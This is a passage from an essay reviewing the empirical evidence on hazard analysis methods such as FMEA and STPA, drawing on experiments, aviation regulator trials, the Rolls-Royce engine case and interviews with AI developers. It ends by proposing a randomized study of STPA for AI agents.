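Gangopadhyay and colleagues want every suggestion to come with its sources, its assumptions and a space for the reviewer's decision, so that plausible text is easier to reject. Suppose a software update changes when an infusion pump warns of a blocked tube. The tool would retrieve the alarm requirement, the old FMEA rows and any complaints, then suggest that a late alarm could leave a patient without enough of the drug. The reviewer can check this against the requirement. If a suggestion has no source, the reviewer should find one or run a test before adding the hazard to the log. The reviewer should not delete the suggestion just because the documents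 don't mention it, since an undocumented hazard may be the most useful thing the model finds.

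## Evidence on who uses hazard analysis and whether it works

A company deciding whether to spend weeks on an FMEA or an STPA can find some evidence, from interviews and experiments, on whether similar organisations use these methods and whether the methods find hazards it would otherwise miss. Only a few cases bear on whether the findings lead to design changes, and there is almost no direct evidence on whether accidents become rarer.

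### Use by AI developers

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports interviews from the summer of 2022 with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Only two were engineers, and none had expertise in safety engineering. People at four of the companies described formal ethics reviews, but much of the work was improvised. Interviewees brainstormed possible harms and read about similar products, and one engineer called the tests for these risks "bespoke for every project".

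The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, then discussed each for ten. The interviewees liked the structure but doubted that their companies would adopt it. Companies judged product teams on what they launched, so nobody gained from an assessment that delayed a launch. Some reviews were optional, and people who found a problem often had no power to get it fixed. One product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Many already knew processes like FMEA, but STPA was less familiar, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before exploring it.

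The paper also describes a smaller study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. They found much the same obstacles: the pace of the industry, a lack of incentives, and teams that underestimated the work involved.

These studies are now mainly of historical interest. The 30 interviews ended about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the interviewees gave first impressions of methods that few of them had tried.

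Later evidence on who uses hazard analysis is patchy. OpenAI published its hazard analysis framework for Codex in 2022, and the engineers behind the ML FMEA revised it after using it in practice. The IBM agent developers filled in bowties because researchers asked them to, which doesn't show that they use bowties in their own work. Published safety frameworks are also incomplete evidence because a company may do more than its public documents describe, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge.

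The use of hazard analysis is hard to measure even in aviation. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report 220,000 downloads of the *STPA Handbook*, but downloads measure interest rather than use. They explain that nobody knows how widely the industry uses STPA because companies don't have to disclose it. A manufacturer may also have a reason not to, since telling a regulator about a newly discovered hazard could delay certification.

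### An experiment with three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Every group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on three different systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, in which they wrote safety requirements for the software.

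| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest, and both differences were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

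The first column, which the paper calls "recall", measures the length of each list. The three figures add up to 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement or the total counts each requirement once for every group that found it. The column therefore can't show how many requirements STPA found that the other methods missed. The scores also don't measure whether a requirement was correct or important. The types in the second column came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method.

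The STPA groups listed 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so they listed only about 10% more per minute. They may also have run out of time, since they used 116 of their 120 minutes on average. Because the students worked in groups, each figure in the table is an average of only three reports.

### Two analyses of an emergency brake

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares, hazard by hazard, what the two methods found in a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another then used FMEA and found 21.

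The paper's diagram shows 13 hazards found by both analyses, but its matching table pairs 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two each. Of the 30 distinct hazards, a team would have missed eight by using STPA alone and 11 by using FMEA alone.

Only the STPA included false signals that make the car brake for no reason, while a failed switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker posing as a measuring device appeared only in the FMEA. The STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for lost and delayed messages. The researchers classified none of the hazards from either method as human error, and they suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But the car brakes by itself only after the driver has failed to respond to a warning, so an analyst could well have considered why drivers ignore warnings.

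This is a counterexample to the handbook's claim that in every evaluation, STPA found everything the traditional methods found. The difference in the analysts' experience may have affected the result, since the STPA analyst had at most five years' experience and the FMEA analyst had 20. With only one analyst per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

Other comparisons are inconclusive. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis for systems with a lot of interacting software. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia used ordinary fault trees and a newer kind meant for model-based development. The researchers found no significant difference between the two in whether the solutions were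 correct, which is a more informative measure than the number of solutions.

### Whether different analysts agree

To separate a method's effect from that of the people using it, several teams have to apply it to the same system. Thomas and Van Houdt describe such a study of STPA, using an aircraft engine controller with known flaws. They report that people with standard training consistently found the flaws, which is a much easier test than producing the same full list of findings. They don't say how many people took part or how similar their other findings were.

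The Ontario radiotherapy study showed that FMEA scores can vary widely even when everyone works from the same list of failure modes. Separate teams that had to write their own lists could also disagree about which failure modes to include.

Disagreement between two teams' hazard lists can also be evidence that both lists are incomplete. The less the lists overlap, the more hazards both teams have probably missed, according to the capture–recapture estimate used for triggering conditions.

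### Trials by aviation authorities

In Thomas and Van Houdt's evaluation, specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. They were not told which problems had occurred in service until afterwards. This makes the evaluation a better test than most, because they couldn't work backwards from a known accident. They found real flaws that independent teams using the usual methods had overlooked, and all of them said that STPA adds value to current practice.

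Still, most of the published results are survey answers, and people who have just completed a course may be inclined to think well of it. Thomas and Van Houdt don't report how many flaws participants found or missed, or how many false alarms they raised. No comparison group spent the same time re-examining the systems with another method. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook that teaches STPA, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

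Hindsight can affect such judgements. In response to one survey question, most participants said STPA would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice. By then the project had held long discussions of those problems, and it is much easier to see how a method could have found a problem when one already knows what it was.

The evaluation did not cover a full certification project, and the participants' views are not their agencies' official positions. Thomas and Van Houdt also acknowledge that FAA staff don't yet have enough experience or guidance to judge the STPAs manufacturers submit.

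The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *STPA-based Safety Analyses of Hydrogen Refuelling and a Fuel Cell Electric Propulsion* describes a trial that began in September 2025 with specialists from the University of Warwick. The regulator wanted to identify the risks of hydrogen aircraft and test whether it could use STPA more widely in its own work.

| | Refuelling | Fuel-cell propulsion |
|---|---|---|
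| Unsafe control actions | 102 | 97 |
| Causal factors | 35 | 47 |
| Proposed mitigations | 30 | 110 |

The two analyses found similar numbers of unsafe control actions, but the one on fuel-cell propulsion proposed nearly four times as many mitigations. Fuel-cell propulsion may need more safeguards, or the analysts may have split them into smaller items. We can't tell which from the counts alone, so they are a poor measure of what the regulator gained.

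The UK Civil Aviation Authority concludes that the project shows STPA can analyse new aviation technology effectively. But the project did not compare STPA with another method, and the authority's specialists still have to decide which findings are real gaps in the regulations. The refuelling analysis was also deliberately narrow, covering only gaseous hydrogen and leaving out leak detection and piping.

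### Whether the findings change designs

A hazard analysis can do little to change a design that is already fixed. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner used STPA to plan flights of a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320, fitted with six electric propellers. They examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways in which giving or withholding one of them could be unsafe. Because the aircraft's design was already fixed, most of the remedies were procedures, such as checking the battery setting before take-off and forbidding operators to swap seats during a flight. The analysts could still influence small details, such as what the operators' displays showed.

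They needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA, and the analysis took much longer than the usual hazard analysis for a flight test. They think STPA is likely to identify more risks than the usual method, but they don't report a side-by-side count. Drawing the control structure had a more concrete benefit, because it exposed mistaken beliefs about the aircraft, such as the assumption that a network switch was a controller.

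Thomas and Van Houdt describe the most persuasive case, which comes from Rolls-Royce. In work published in 2014, analysts applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed the standard reviews and two years of flight testing. They found a single failure that could have catastrophic effects and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several design changes late in development.

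Other aircraft had engine control systems with the same purpose, which regulators approved without an STPA. In two events, one of these systems unexpectedly shut down both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the causes matched those the STPA had identified years earlier. The remedies after the second event included new procedures and a software change, which matched the earlier recommendations.

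The analysis came before the shutdowns, so it did not benefit from hindsight, and its findings led to design changes. But this is a single case that advocates of the method chose and reported, and the shutdowns happened in systems similar to the one Rolls-Royce analysed, not in that system itself. Judging how well STPA predicts problems would also require knowing how many of its other warnings came true and how often STPA teams missed problems that later occurred.

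### Evidence from machine-learning systems

Most published analyses of systems with learned components are demonstrations. A researcher applies a method to an example system, often one that exists only in a simulator or on paper, and shows that the method produces a sensible table. This shows that the method can be used, but not that it finds more hazards than the same people would find in an hour's discussion. The researchers have often invented or adapted the method, so they know it better than an ordinary team would and have an interest in its success. Trials of language models as analysts have a related weakness, since most score a model by how well it agrees with a list of hazards written by experts.

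The Würzburg radiotherapy department came closer to a real test when it compared its predicted failures with a year of recorded irregularities. Other organisations could do the same with little effort. They would need to save the original analysis before the system goes into use, so that nobody can add a hazard after it has caused trouble, and record how they discovered each later problem.

### Whether accidents become rarer

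*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* states that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. It adds that regulatory and organisational changes accompanied the adoption of safety engineering in medical devices and cars. Over the same decades, engineers made better components and investigators learned from earlier crashes, so a fall in accidents can't show how much any one method contributed.

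Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that it is unreasonable to demand direct proof because serious accidents are too rare, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a type of aircraft has one serious accident per million flights, and a better analysis would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a study would need roughly 50 accidents in one group and 25 in the other, which would take about 50 million flights in each group. No manufacturer would build half its aircraft with a method it believed to be worse.

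The rarity of serious accidents is a good reason not to wait for accident statistics, but it doesn't justify the lack of other evidence. Researchers can measure whether teams find known faults, whether different teams agree, and whether their recommendations remove a fault that a tester can reproduce. Rarity is also less of a problem for many AI systems, because an agent may handle more tasks in a week than an airline operates flights in a year, and minor failures, such as an email to the wrong person, are common enough to count. A drop in minor failures would not prove that catastrophes had become less likely, since the two may have different causes, but it would be better evidence that hazard analysis works than a longer list of hazards.

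### A feasible study

To test whether STPA works, several companies could together recruit 40 teams that are each about to build an agent. A researcher would randomly assign half of the teams to carry out an STPA and the other half to spend the same number of hours reviewing their design however they liked. The hours need to be equal because extra attention alone may find more hazards. Teams that volunteer for an STPA are probably more careful already, so the researcher should not let teams choose their group.

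Before release, the researchers would record every design change that resulted from each review. Outside testers would then check whether the old design had the fault and whether the change removed it. For six months after release, the same testers would look for serious faults in all 40 agents without knowing which teams had used STPA. The study shouldn't rely on the teams' own incident reports, because a team that has done an STPA may add monitoring and so notice more failures.

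Suppose agents from the ordinary reviews average ten serious faults each, and the underlying number varies between agents by about 60% of the average. With 20 agents in each group, the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in faults. Detecting a 30% reduction would take about 60 agents in each group.

Finding facilitators may be harder than recruiting the teams. Thomas and Van Houdt advise that every STPA project include an expert facilitator, a role that usually takes years of experience. If the study used beginners and found no benefit, defenders of STPA could blame the facilitators' inexperience. A good result with the best facilitators available might not apply to an ordinary company. The researchers could assign experts to half the STPA teams and newly trained facilitators to the rest, but they would need more teams to compare the two groups reliably.
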